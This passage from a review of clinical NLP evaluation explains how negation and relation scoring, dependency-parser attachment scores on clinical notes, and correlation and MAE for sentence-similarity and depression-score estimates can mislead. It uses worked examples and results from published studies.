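Nghiem and colleagues estimate that the best model could cut the time needed to extract histories by more than 20%, because its output would need about 76 corrections for every 100 reference phrases. They assumed, without timing anyone, that correcting an error takes as long as extracting a phrase by hand and that confirming a correct phrase takes no time.

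### Negation, time and whose problem it is

"Denies chest pain", "chest pain last year" and "father had chest pain" all mention chest pain, but none describes a current symptom of the patient. A system can correctly extract "chest pain" from all three and still wrongly record it as a current symptom. To detect such errors, the reference annotations must record attributes of each mention, such as negation, time and who had the symptom, and the score must depend on them.

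*Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* summarises how researchers gradually added these attributes through i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a series of competitions on clinical records with identifying details removed. The 2009 competition covered drug names, dosages, modes, frequencies, durations and reasons for treatment. The 2010 competition added problems, treatments and tests. By 2012 the annotations included polarity (whether an event happened) and modality (whether it was factual, conditional, possible or proposed). For problems, the annotators also used the six labels still used in the BRIDGE task.

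An evaluator can score attributes on reference phrases supplied to the system, or only on phrases the system finds itself. The second method is closer to real use, but a low score can mean either that the system missed phrases or that it gave them the wrong attributes. Hsu and Roberts tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on the 2012 data with three prompting methods. It found 68%, 40% and 28% of the events (its recall), and its polarity scores were 0.64, 0.38 and 0.27. Each polarity score was about 95% of recall, so the model apparently got polarity right for nearly every event it found, and the low scores mostly reflect missed events.

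If most of the problems in a test set are present, a single accuracy score for negation can mislead in the opposite direction, as with the program that always answers "no". Separate scores for present and absent problems avoid this. *Identifying Adverse Events in Outpatients With Prostate Cancer Using Pharmaceutical Care Records*, a Japanese study, distinguished symptoms that patients had from symptoms they did not have. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* gives the study's F1 scores as 0.70 for symptoms that were present and 0.78 for those that were absent.

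### Links between items, and whole events

Suppose a patient takes warfarin 5 mg and bisoprolol 2.5 mg. If a system swaps the doses, it has still found both drugs and both doses, and it scores 1.00 on any rule that looks only at phrases. An evaluator who wants to detect the swap must score the relations between items. The usual rule, in the notation of Chen and colleagues simplified, is:

Relation score = [right type] × [right first phrase] × [right second phrase]

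Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so one wrong part makes the whole relation wrong.

An event consists of a trigger, the word that expresses it, and arguments, which give the details. In "Started warfarin 5 mg on Monday", the trigger is "started" and the arguments are the drug, the dose and the day. Under the standard scoring rule, an argument counts as correct only if the trigger has the right type and exact boundaries. A system that labels the trigger as stopping a drug therefore gets no credit for the trigger or the three arguments, which seems fair, since the record would be dangerously wrong. A system that returns "started warfarin" as the trigger also gets no credit for any of them, although clinicians would consider that error less serious.

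Scores for relations also depend on whether the system is given the phrases to link or has to find them itself. In the 2018 competition of n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges), the successor to i2b2, teams linked drugs to details such as strength, frequency, reason and adverse events. Christopoulou, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Adverse drug events and medication relation extraction in electronic health records*, describe the entry that came third. Its F1 was 94.7% when the organisers supplied the reference phrases and 87.7% when the system had to find the phrases itself.

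Both figures are micro-averages, so they barely reflect the links between a drug and an adverse event, which made up only about 3% of the links in the training data. About a fifth of these drug and adverse event links crossed sentence boundaries, so the i2b2 practice of marking relations only within a sentence would have excluded them from the test.

Errors compound when several parts must all be right. If a system gets each of five fields right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Long lists have the same problem. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) used recent Gemini models to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, and doctors judged 97.2% of the sampled discharge medication items correct. At that rate, a list of ten medicines would be entirely correct about 75% of the time if errors were independent.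 Errors tend to cluster in difficult notes, so the share of perfect lists is probably higher.

Katz and colleagues measured the compounding directly.

| What the system had to do | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find drugs and symptoms | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Link each harmful drug to its symptom, in notes known to record an adverse event | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Do the same after first picking out those notes | 0.25 | 0.34 |

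The matching rule also changed the apparent reasons for missed pairs. In notes known to record an adverse event, 57% of the missed pairs counted as failures to find a phrase under strict matching, and 43% as failures in linking. Under lenient matching, 96% counted as failures in linking. Katz and colleagues conclude that finding phrases is "essentially solved" under lenient matching and that future work should concentrate on linking. This conclusion is too strong, because the lenient F1 for symptoms was only 0.64 and the analysis covers missed pairs, not false ones. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs the system reported were wrong, and some of those errors may have come from phrases it should not have extracted.

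### When the model returns text without positions

Older extraction systems label words in the note itself, so the position of each phrase is known. A generative model instead writes a new list, such as "warfarin, 5 mg, daily", without recording where each item came from. If a note mentions chest pain twice, once for the patient and once for her father, "chest pain" in the list could come from either mention. If the model writes "thoracic pain" instead, searching the note for that phrase finds nothing.

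Developers can ask the model to copy the note and insert tags around each phrase, as Nghiem and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This preserves positions as long as the model copies accurately. Hsu and Roberts had the model return a structured list, which their software then matched to the text. Processing the note one sentence at a time helped, partly because a phrase has fewer possible positions in a short passage. On the 2018 n2c2 data, this gave a strict F1 of 0.72 and a lenient F1 of 0.81. The lenient score was about equal to the average for the teams that competed that year. As in BRIDGE's extraction tasks, a correct finding in the wrong format counted as a miss.

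Another approach compares extracted values and ignores their positions in the text. The model fills in a form, and the evaluator checks each field against a reference form. This avoids disagreements about where an entity begins and ends, but introduces disagreements about how to record the information. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), a few recurring mismatches accounted for 147 of 485 false negatives and 159 of 608 false positives, and they occurred even when the extracted content was clinically correct. For instance, some temperature units had one code in the form's definition and another in the reference. In other cases, the model put relevant information in a field that the annotators rarely used.

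Comparing extracted values is reasonable when only the completed form matters. Their positions in the text are still useful for safety because a nurse who doubts an entry can go straight to the sentence it came from.

### Grading errors by clinical importance

In the warfarin example, a system that misses "daily" and one that misses the penicillin allergy both score 0.89. No rule about boundaries, attributes or links will distinguish the two systems, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge their errors.

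*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows how much a judgement of correctness can change when a clinician reviews it. An automatic grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found 15 correct, 15 with clinically insignificant errors and 48 with clinically significant ones. Counting only clinically significant errors lowered the error rate from 4.7% to about 2.9%. The true rate could be higher, because in this analysis the oncologist did not review the answers that the grader had passed.

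The same study also tested a reworded version of each question. In 16 cases, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. A test that includes only one wording of each question would count some of those cases as successes.

Other studies sort errors without grading how harmful they are. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) compared a model's answers with 4,214 that trained staff had extracted from records for clinical registries. The model matched 87% exactly and 2% partly, got 9% wrong and declined to answer 1%. Counting refusals separately is useful because a person can fill in a blank but may never notice a wrong entry. The model did much worse on questions that required clinical interpretation than on questions about whether the record mentioned a drug or event. The overall accuracy of 90% does not show this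 difference, and it falls to 84% when each question counts equally, regardless of how often it came up.

Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors check a sample of extracted items against the original notes, making 13,744 decisions in total. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. These figures are much higher than the F1 scores above, partly because the models are newer and partly because a doctor reading the note accepts any wording that preserves the meaning. The doctors disagreed most often about test results, where the model also did worst, so some of the apparent errors there may be matters of opinion.

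## Attachment scores for parsing clinical sentences

Some extraction programs use the grammar of a sentence to decide whether a finding is present, or which dose goes with which drug. They get the grammar from a dependency parser, which links each word to its head and labels the link, for example as subject or object. The main verb has no head in the sentence, so the parser links it to an artificial root.

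The table shows the reference parse of "She denies fever but reports severe chest pain today." and the heads that two imaginary parsers choose.

| Word | Correct head | Relation | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | denies | subject | denies | denies |
| denies | root | root | root | root |
| fever | denies | object | denies | denies |
| but | reports | conjunction | reports | reports |
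| reports | denies | joined clause | denies | denies |
| severe | pain | adjective | pain | pain |
| chest | pain | compound | pain | pain |
| pain | reports | object | reports | denies |
| today | reports | time | pain | reports |
| . | denies | punctuation | denies | denies |

Three scores are in common use:

- Unlabelled attachment score (UAS) = words with the right head / all words.
- Labelled attachment score (LAS) = words with the right head and the right label / all words.
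- Label accuracy = words with the right label, whatever their head / all words.

Each parser gets nine of the ten heads right, counting the full stop as a word, so both have a UAS of 90%. Their LAS is also 90% if the labels on those nine words are correct. Parser A's mistake is harmless, because the patient has chest pain today on either reading. Parser B makes chest pain something else she denies. *Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm* describes software that marks a mention as negative if its head is a negation word, as in "she denies any self-harm". If software applied the same rule to symptoms, parser B's error would lead it to record that the patient has no chest pain.

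Label accuracy favours parser B, which can score 100% because it correctly labels "pain" as an object, despite attaching it to the wrong verb. Parser A may lose a mark because some annotation schemes label a time expression differently when it modifies a noun.

Parsers learn from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with reference parses. A transition-based parser builds its analysis step by step, usually from left to right. It reads "She" and "denies", attaches "She" to "denies", then reads "fever" and attaches it to "denies" too. At each step a trained model chooses between attaching a word and reading the next one, and an early mistake can cause later ones. A graph-based parser instead scores the possible links between words and looks for the highest-scoring tree for the whole sentence.

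### Why clinical notes are hard to parse

Most English parsers were trained on edited prose, often the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. A clinical note might read "Denies CP/SOB. Lungs clear. Meds: lisinopril 10 mg daily, aspirin." The first sentence has no subject and abbreviates chest pain and shortness of breath. "Lungs clear" has no verb, though a parser may tag "clear" as one, and the list of medicines has no obvious root. *Clinical Text Summarization with Syntax-Based Negation and Semantic Concept Identification* (2020) reports that its negation detector could fail on fragments and abbreviations because its parser might not analyse them correctly.

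Published scores leave out many of these difficult cases. MiPACQ, a treebank of notes from the Mayo Clinic, has 13,091 sentences, but the two main comparisons of parsers used only 10,661 of them. The researchers dropped sentences with fewer than five tokens (words or punctuation marks), some of which were section headings. "No chest pain." has four tokens, so this rule would exclude it.

### How tokenisation, punctuation and annotation rules move the score

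Before parsing, software must split the text into sentences and tokens. If it keeps "follow-up" as one token and the reference has three, the tokens in the two analyses no longer match one to one. Evaluators then compute precision and recall over the tokens and report F1 as the attachment score.

Differences in tokenization can change attachment scores by more than the gap between a good parser and a mediocre one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Biomedical and Clinical English Model Packages in the Stanza Python NLP Library*, compared their free toolkit, Stanza, with the scispaCy toolkit on CRAFT, a treebank of journal articles. On raw text, Stanza's labeled attachment score (LAS) was 89.67% and scispaCy's was 77.74%. When both received the reference tokens and parts of speech, the scores were 92.10% and 87.52%. Much of Stanza's 12-point lead on raw text came from scispaCy's different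 treatment of hyphenated words.

Stanza also has a parser for clinical notes, with a UAS of 85.44% and an LAS of 82.81%. These figures need care because no large clinical treebank was publicly available, so the developers generated the reference parses automatically. They took 800 notes from MIMIC-III, split them with another program's tokeniser, and ran Stanza's general English parser on the result. The scores therefore measure how closely the clinical parser's output matches the general parser's, including its errors. When the general parser had to split the notes itself, its LAS was only 75.97%, although the reference consisted of its own parses. Nearly all of the 24-point shortfall from 100% must come from splitting the same text differently.

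Punctuation rules matter less, but they still affect comparisons. Without the full stop, each parser in the example gets eight of nine heads right and scores 89%. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) excluded punctuation from a test on general English, which removed 3,096 of 25,094 tokens. They also required relation subtypes to match exactly, which the rules of a 2018 competition did not. They caution that attachment scores are directly comparable only when such choices match.

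The reference parse depends on conventions that differ between schemes, such as whether a noun attaches to its preposition or the preposition to the noun. Verspoor, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *A corpus of full-text journal articles is a robust evaluation tool*, describe how the CRAFT annotators changed their treatment of "due to" during the project, from two nested phrases to a single preposition, and corrected their earlier work. A parser trained on the old convention would score lower on "anaemia due to blood loss" even if its parse represented the meaning correctly.

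### Parser comparisons on clinical treebanks

Zhang, Tiryaki and colleagues (2019) provide the most useful comparison on clinical text with human-checked references, in *Parsing clinical text using the state-of-the-art deep learning based parsers*. They tested four neural parsers on MiPACQ and on 1,025 sentences from progress notes, first as trained on the Penn Treebank and then after retraining on clinical sentences. For the retrained parsers, they used nine-tenths of a treebank for training and the rest for testing, in rotation. The table gives UAS and LAS in percent for the three parsers with full results.

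| Parser | MiPACQ, news training | MiPACQ, retrained | Progress notes, news training | Progress notes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 80.62 / 77.59 | 90.49 / 89.00 | 75.76 / 71.21 | 84.01 / 80.72 |
| Bist | 81.08 / 78.20 | 90.72 / 89.25 | 75.01 / 71.05 | 82.26 / 78.94 |
| jPTDP | 79.47 / 74.62 | 88.50 / 85.53 | 75.51 / 60.24 | 77.59 / 71.58 |

The Bist parser's UAS was 93.2% on news text and about 12 points lower on MiPACQ. Retraining reduced the share of words assigned the wrong head from 19% to 9%, the best result in the study. An older parser without a neural network had reached an LAS of 83.63% after retraining on MiPACQ, though with a different split of the data.

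Annotated clinical sentences helped the parsers more than exposure to clinical vocabulary did. The parsers start from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how each word is used. Replacing vectors learned from news with vectors learned from MIMIC-III changed the LAS of the Stanford and Bist parsers by about half a point at most. It helped jPTDP slightly more.

Scores on the progress notes were lower throughout, and retraining improved them less reliably. The fourth parser, Dependency-tf, has only one published score per test. With retraining, that score rose from 79.14% to 88.65% on MiPACQ but fell from 78.02% to 76.72% on the progress notes. The progress-note treebank is a tenth of the size of MiPACQ, which probably explains much of the difference. All the retrained parsers would probably score lower at a new hospital, because their training and test sentences came from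 the same collection.

*Parsing clinical text* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) had earlier found a similar pattern with three older parsers. The study scored phrase-structure trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases such as "severe chest pain". Its metric, bracketing F-measure, is the F1 for those phrases, so it can't be compared directly with UAS or LAS. When trained on news text, the parsers scored 67% to 70% on progress notes and 74% to 75% on MiPACQ. Retraining on clinical text alone raised the best scores to 73.68% on progress notes and 83.72% on MiPACQ. Adding some Wall Street Journal sentences to the clinical training data raised the best MiPACQ score to 84.15%.

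The 2015 study also gives examples of the errors that remained. In "He denies any problem with chest pain, dyspnea on exertion at this time", a parser failed to attach "on exertion" to "dyspnea" (breathlessness), so the parse lost the circumstance that makes the symptom informative. Another sentence describes a chest X-ray with "no signs of infiltrate and scant pulmonary congestion". Jiang and colleagues say that "no signs" should cover both findings and count the parser as wrong for separating them. But the parser's reading, that the X-ray showed a little congestion, seems at least as natural. An attachment score would count it as an error, although the right answer depends on what the doctor saw.

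### Whether a better parse improves the final result

An attachment score weights every link equally, although a program that uses the parse may need only a few of them. In task-based evaluation, researchers put different parsers into the same system and compare the final output each one produces.

In *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?*, Gómez-Rodríguez, Alonso-Alonso and Vilares (2017) compared four parsers in software that uses grammatical rules to judge whether a review is favourable. The parsers' labelled attachment scores (LAS) ranged from 88.35% to 91.84%. On 2,000 film reviews, the software was right 72.00% to 72.95% of the time, and the parser with the highest LAS gave the lowest accuracy. These differences in accuracy were well within what chance could produce. Accuracy fell when they trained a parser on so little data that its LAS dropped to about 76% or below, and they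 suggest that an LAS of around 80% is good enough for this task.

That threshold may be too low for clinical notes. A reviewer often expresses the same opinion several times, so the software can misread one sentence and still classify the review correctly, but a clinical note may mention a penicillin allergy only once.

Some evidence suggests that parsing helps detect negation. *NegBio* (2017) describes a tool that uses dependency patterns to find negated and uncertain findings in radiology reports. Across four datasets, the tool improved on NegEx, a widely used method based on word patterns, by an average of 9.5% in precision and 5.1% in F1. The comparison is between two complete tools, so the parse may not account for the whole gain.

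Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, trained a negation detector on both nearby words and grammatical links. The feature most strongly associated with negation was a dependency path from a word such as "no" to the finding. Such a path can connect "no" to "wheezing" in "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing", even though they are more than five words apart. But the next strongest feature was the presence of "no" among the five words before the finding, and the study did not test the detector without the grammatical links.

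In the same study, grammatical features did not make the detector reliable on unfamiliar notes, and its performance depended heavily on the training data. On a collection of radiology and breast cancer notes, F1 was 0.94 when the training data included notes from that collection, but 0.79 when the detector was trained only on three other collections. On sentences assembled to test NegEx, the detector scored 0.70 after training on other collections, while NegEx scored 0.95. NegEx had an advantage on those sentences because its developers had worked with reports from the same medical centre.

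An overall parsing score can also hide poor performance on negation. *Benchmarking natural-language parsers for biological applications using dependency graphs*, a study of biology text, separately scored links to and from words such as "not", "without" and "absence". One parser had an F1 of 0.805 on these links and another had 0.705, a much clearer difference than on any other task in the study. For clinical use, this separate score seems more informative than a one-point gain in overall LAS.

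The evidence for relation extraction is also mixed. *Mining clinical relationships from patient narratives* found that adding features from a parser trained on news text, and not adapted to medicine, raised F1 by about three points, to 0.72. The gain was about four points for linking negation words to what they negate, and for linking treatments or tests to the reason for them.

In *Relation extraction between the clinical entities based on the shortest dependency path* (2019), Ningthoujam, Yadav and colleagues tested whether a specialised parser would improve relation extraction. Their system classifies the relation between two items using only the words on the shortest path between them in the parse. For "A biopsy of this mass was consistent with hematoma", the path from the test to the finding is "a biopsy consistent with hematoma". They trained a parser on about 53,000 clinical sentences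 and reached a UAS of 93.15% and an LAS of 92.01%. The relation system's F1 was 0.928 with this parser and 0.929 with the general Stanford parser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence against better parsing than it seems. The study gives no attachment score for the Stanford parser on the same sentences, so that parser may have been just as accurate as the specialised one. The overall F1 also includes pairs with no relation, on which both versions of the system scored about 0.97, while the scores for five actual relations ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. A better parser could help with these harder cases without changing the overall F1 much. In one sentence, the Stanford parser attached "findings" to "seen" instead of to the results of an MRI scan, and the system missed that the scan had revealed a brain injury, a relation it found when using the specialised parser.

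### Parsing with language models

Many newer systems don't use a separate parser. The models that Nghiem and colleagues tested extract a patient's history directly from the note, so there is no parse to score, and evaluators have to check negation in the extracted items. Attachment scores still matter for tools whose rules rely on a parse, and researchers have continued to improve parsing by using language models.

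In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned language models by training them further on treebanks, which are collections of parsed sentences. The models identify parts of speech, then heads, then labels. Taking these steps in order raised the LAS of one small OpenAI model from 91.4% to 93.5%. The best model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reached a UAS of 95.5% and an LAS of 94.1% on English web text, compared with 93.4% and 91.5% for UDPipe, an established parser. The fine-tuned models had the highest LAS in all 17 languages tested. They were less good at splitting text into words, especially in Japanese.

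Language models do much worse without fine-tuning. Afridi and colleagues had two open-weight models parse 2,077 English sentences from the correct tokens. With no examples, LAS was 64.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 62.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Three parsed examples with similar grammar raised the scores to 72.4% and 73.2%, each model's best result. Stanza scored 88.0% under the same rules. Both language models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger current models might well do better.

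Neither study tests clinical text, and published tests of such parsers on clinical notes are hard to find. The 94.1% score on web text is therefore weak evidence of how well a fine-tuned model would parse "Denies CP/SOB". A useful test would have to include the fragments and lists that earlier studies removed.

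## Correlation and mean absolute error for similarity and severity scores

Some clinical systems return a number, such as a rating of how similar two sentences are or an estimate of how depressed a patient is. Accuracy doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is, so evaluators usually measure how far the predictions are from the reference scores, or how closely the two rise and fall together.

With p for a predicted score, t for the reference score and n for the number of patients, the usual metrics are:

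- Mean absolute error (MAE) = sum of |p − t| / n, the average size of the gap.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √(sum of (p − t)² / n). Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so RMSE is never lower than MAE.
- Bias = sum of (p − t) / n, the average gap with its sign. A negative bias means that the system underrates patients on average.
- Pearson correlation = sum of (p − mean p)(t − mean t) / √(sum of (p − mean p)² × sum of (t − mean t)²). It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend.
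- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is the Pearson correlation of the patients' ranks. It is 1 whenever the system puts the patients in the right order.

Suppose five patients have true depression scores of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and a clinic offers an assessment to anyone with a score of 10 or more. Three of the five should get one.

| | System A: half the true score | System B: always 12 | System C: right except for one patient |
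|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 4 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | undefined | 0.24 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | undefined | 0.21 |
| MAE | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| RMSE | 6.6 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Bias | −6.0 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Correctly flagged (of 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged (of 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

System A has a perfect correlation, but the clinic would contact only one of the three patients who need an assessment. Doubling the system's output would correct this. System B has a lower MAE than system A, but its output cannot be corrected because it provides no information about who is ill. System C has the lowest MAE and the highest RMSE because its only error is to rate the most severely ill patient 4. *ADAPTS* (2026), which compares a language model's symptom ratings with those of experts, reports RMSE alongside MAE to penalise such large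 misreadings.

Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. Correlation therefore suits a clinic that wants to see the most severely ill patients first, but not one that acts at a fixed cut-off. Some papers report the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when the predictions have the wrong average or the wrong spread:

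Concordance = 2 × covariance of p and t / (variance of p + variance of t + (mean p − mean t)²)

System A's concordance is only 0.42.

MAE is hard to interpret without the scale and a baseline. An MAE of 1 is large on a severity scale from 0 to 3 but small on one from 0 to 24. The natural baseline is a program like system B that gives every patient the same typical score. Correlation depends on the sample, because a high correlation is easier to achieve on a mix of healthy and severely ill people than on patients who all have moderate symptoms.

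### Similarity between clinical sentences

Wang and colleagues' 2019 sentence similarity task scored systems by Pearson correlation on 412 test pairs. Thirty-three teams entered 87 systems. The best system, from IBM Research, reached 0.90, and the median was 0.83. The best of three simple measures of shared wording reached 0.37, but the comparison slightly disadvantages these measures because the pairs were selected for similar wording and so varied less in it.

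The mix of test pairs probably helped the correlations. About 65% of the pairs had a reference score below 2 and 20% had a score of 4 or more, so a system could achieve a high correlation by separating unrelated sentences from near-duplicates, even if it ordered the pairs within each group badly. *Benchmarking Effectiveness and Efficiency of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Textual Similarity* (Chen, Rankine and colleagues, 2021) reports results that fit this explanation. The team had entered the second-placed system and later tested five neural models on the same task. BioSentVec had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.85, and a rank correlation of 0.77. ClinicalBERT had a slightly lower Pearson correlation, 0.84, but the highest rank correlation, 0.81.

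Chen and colleagues also urge caution because the top systems' correlations of about 0.9 are much higher than the annotators' kappa of 0.6. The caution is sensible, but kappa and correlation are different measures, so they can't be compared directly. Averaging the two annotators' ratings should also have made the reference less noisy than either set alone. The annotators' disagreement is a better reason to ignore small differences between systems. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the winner and any of the next five teams, whose correlations went down to 0.87.

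Defining "similar" is a harder problem. On the annotators' scale, 3 means roughly equivalent with some important information different, 2 means not equivalent but sharing some details, and 1 means dissimilar but on the same topic. An annotator could defend any of these scores for "warfarin 5 mg daily" and "warfarin 0.5 mg daily", or for "reports chest pain" and "denies chest pain". A doctor searching for every mention of warfarin would want a high score for the first pair, but software that removes redundant text needs a low one, because deleting the wrong sentence would leave a dose ten times too high or too low in the summary.

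Systems of the time made some of their largest errors on sentence pairs that differ in a drug or dose. In *Predicting Semantic Similarity Between Clinical Sentence Pairs Using Transformer Models*, Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2021) examined the 100 largest errors of their own entry, which had a correlation of 0.87. The system overestimated the similarity in 77 of them. The most obvious cause was pairs of prescriptions, such as ibuprofen every four hours and gabapentin at bedtime, which follow the same template but name different drugs and doses.

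ClinicalBERT often made the opposite error, scoring similar pairs too low. It gave 2.3 to the pair "He denies chest pain or shortness of breath" and "He denies shortness of breath or chest pain", which the annotators had rated 5. Its RMSE was about 1.6 points on pairs with a reference score of 4 or more (a mean squared error above 2.5), compared with about 1.0 across all pairs.

These models are old, and current ones may handle such pairs much better, but the metric's weakness remains. If a system gives a pair with a tenfold dose difference a score of 4.5 when the reference score is 2, the error adds only about 0.015 to the mean squared error over 412 pairs and hardly changes the correlation. To test whether the software can safely remove text, an evaluator could collect pairs that differ only in a drug, a dose or a negation, and count how many the system scores high enough to delete.

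### Estimating depression scores from conversations

The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire on which people rate how often they have had each of eight symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 24, and 10 or more is the usual cut-off for a positive screen, which is not a diagnosis. The PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts and has a maximum total of 27.

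Most research on estimating these scores from language uses one family of English interviews. DAIC-WOZ has 189 interviews by an animated interviewer that a person controls from another room. E-DAIC extends it to 275 and includes interviews by a fully automatic version. Four studies from 2026 show the range of methods:

- Wu, Li and He (2026), in *EmoTrack*, combine a language model's scores for 23 clinical features with a numerical representation of each thing the patient said. Their model estimates each symptom and adds up the results.
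- Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, remove the interviewer's speech and analyse the participant's words, voice and face together.
- Chen and Peng (2026), in *HiMA-MDD*, divide the symptoms among several language-model agents, have another agent check their scores, and then correct the scores statistically.
- Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, estimate PHQ-9 scores from people's first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health chatbot. All of them work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes it.

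| Study | Conversations | People tested | MAE | MAE of a comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | 47 | 2.47 | 2.82 (best of the earlier methods they ran) |
| Tang and colleagues | E-DAIC | 56 | 3.30 | 3.76 (best earlier result they found) |
| Chen and Peng | E-DAIC | 56 | 3.41 | 3.98 (best of the other systems they ran) |
| Tieleman and colleagues | Chatbot, PHQ-9 | 422 | 3.98 | 4.07 (their model without extra training data) |

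The table does not rank the systems, because their scores come from different datasets. When Wu and colleagues ran their DAIC-WOZ model on E-DAIC without retraining it, its MAE rose from 2.47 to 3.70, which is higher than the MAE of either E-DAIC system in the table.

The systems clearly beat a constant guess. SIGMA had an RMSE of 4.13 with voice, video and transcript together, and 4.08 with the transcript alone. With only voice or only video, its RMSE was about 6.4, no better than predicting roughly the average for everyone, so nearly all the useful information came from the words. For the chatbot users, guessing 16 for everyone would give an MAE of a little over 5, judging by the number of people in each severity band, compared with the model's 3.98.

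The evidence that one system is better than another is much weaker. Wu and colleagues report a 12.5% lower MAE than the best earlier method, but on 47 people the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.16 to 0.82 points, so the true difference could be zero. Tang and colleagues give a standard deviation of only 0.06 for their MAE, but this measures variation between training runs, not how much the MAE depends on which 56 people were in the test set. SIGMA's ROC AUC for a positive screen was 0.89 on the test set and 0.76 on the 56 people in the development set.

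Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested how reliable rankings on the E-DAIC test set are. They built 96 versions of a depression classifier and ranked them twice, by cross-validation on the 219 participants outside the test set and by the official test. The version that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the official winner had come 41st in cross-validation. When they repeatedly resampled the 56 test participants, the official winner came first only 32% of the time. The audit used F1 for a yes-or-no label rather than MAE, but the E-DAIC results in the table come from the same 56 people. The 0.11-point gap between SIGMA and HiMA-MDD is therefore very weak evidence of which is better.

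The audit also raises doubts about using these models in other settings. A published system for Chinese interviews had an F1 of about 0.95 on its own collection but 0.27 on another Chinese collection. In E-DAIC, a text model's predicted probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher for passages full of talk about symptoms than for other passages from the same people. Such talk is reasonable evidence for a model to use, since patients who describe insomnia and hopelessness are often depressed. But the difference suggests that the models may work poorly for patients who avoid talking about their symptoms, or in conversations where nobody asks about them.

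### Symptom errors that cancel in the total

A total score can be right even when the symptom scores added to get it are wrong. If a system rates a patient's insomnia two points too low and restlessness two points too high, the error in the total is zero.

Wu and colleagues checked their model for bias on each symptom, using 35 interviews that had reference scores. The model underrated fatigue by 0.46 points on average, sleep problems by 0.34 and appetite problems by 0.23. It overrated psychomotor change (unusual slowness or restlessness) by 0.46 and loss of interest by 0.20. Across all eight symptoms the biases partly cancel, so the average total looks nearly right, at about 0.6 points too low.

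Errors also cancel within individual patients. If each patient's errors all went in the same direction, the MAE for totals would equal the sum of the eight symptom MAEs, which is 5.1 points. It was 2.47, though on different participants. The symptom scores are poor partly because the developers trained this version only on totals, which had given the lowest error for totals. They say the symptom scores would need separate validation before use. A doctor should not rely on them to choose a treatment for insomnia.

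With the PHQ-9, this problem could hide a more urgent symptom, suicidal thoughts, which 61% of users in the chatbot study reported to at least some degree. A three-point error on that question counts the same in the total as a three-point error on fatigue, and errors on other questions can offset it entirely. Software that estimates only the total, as this model does, can't show which patients reported suicidal thoughts.

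### Errors around the cut-off

Mean absolute error (MAE) is a poor guide to how many patients a clinic would miss, because it measures the size of an error and not whether the error changes the screening decision. If the screening cutoff is 10, an estimate of 9 for a patient whose true score is 10 adds only one point to the total error, but the patient is missed. A patient whose true score is 20 still screens positive with an estimate of 12, even though that error adds eight points.

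SIGMA's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the true scores, but at the cut-off of 10 its recall was 0.59 and its specificity 0.90. When Tang and colleagues averaged the predictions from five training runs, the system missed 10 of the 21 people who should have screened positive, including three with true scores between 16 and 19. On average, it overestimated true scores of 0 to 4 by 2.4 points and underestimated those of 10 to 19 by about the same amount.

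This pull towards the middle is common, because a model with little information about a patient keeps its expected error low by predicting a score near the average. Which patients it misclassifies depends on where that average is. Only 86 of the 275 people in E-DAIC score 10 or more, so the model tends to place depressed patients below the cut-off of 10. Among the chatbot users, 82% score 10 or more and the average is 16, so the model places people with few symptoms above the cut-off. At the same cut-off, Tieleman and colleagues report a recall of 0.92 but a specificity of only 0.64.

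The overall MAE in that study was 3.98, but it varied widely between severity bands. It was between 3.1 and 3.4 for the three middle bands, 5.0 for severe depression and 6.4 for minimal symptoms. The model placed only 1 of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right band. Tieleman and colleagues therefore also report macro-MAE, the plain average of the bands' MAEs, which was 4.22. Some of the error may lie in the questionnaires, since people sometimes click through them without reading. A language model reviewed 750 of the transcripts and classified 10% as contradicting the person's questionnaire score, with a rate of 33% in the minimal band, though these classifications are only suggestive.

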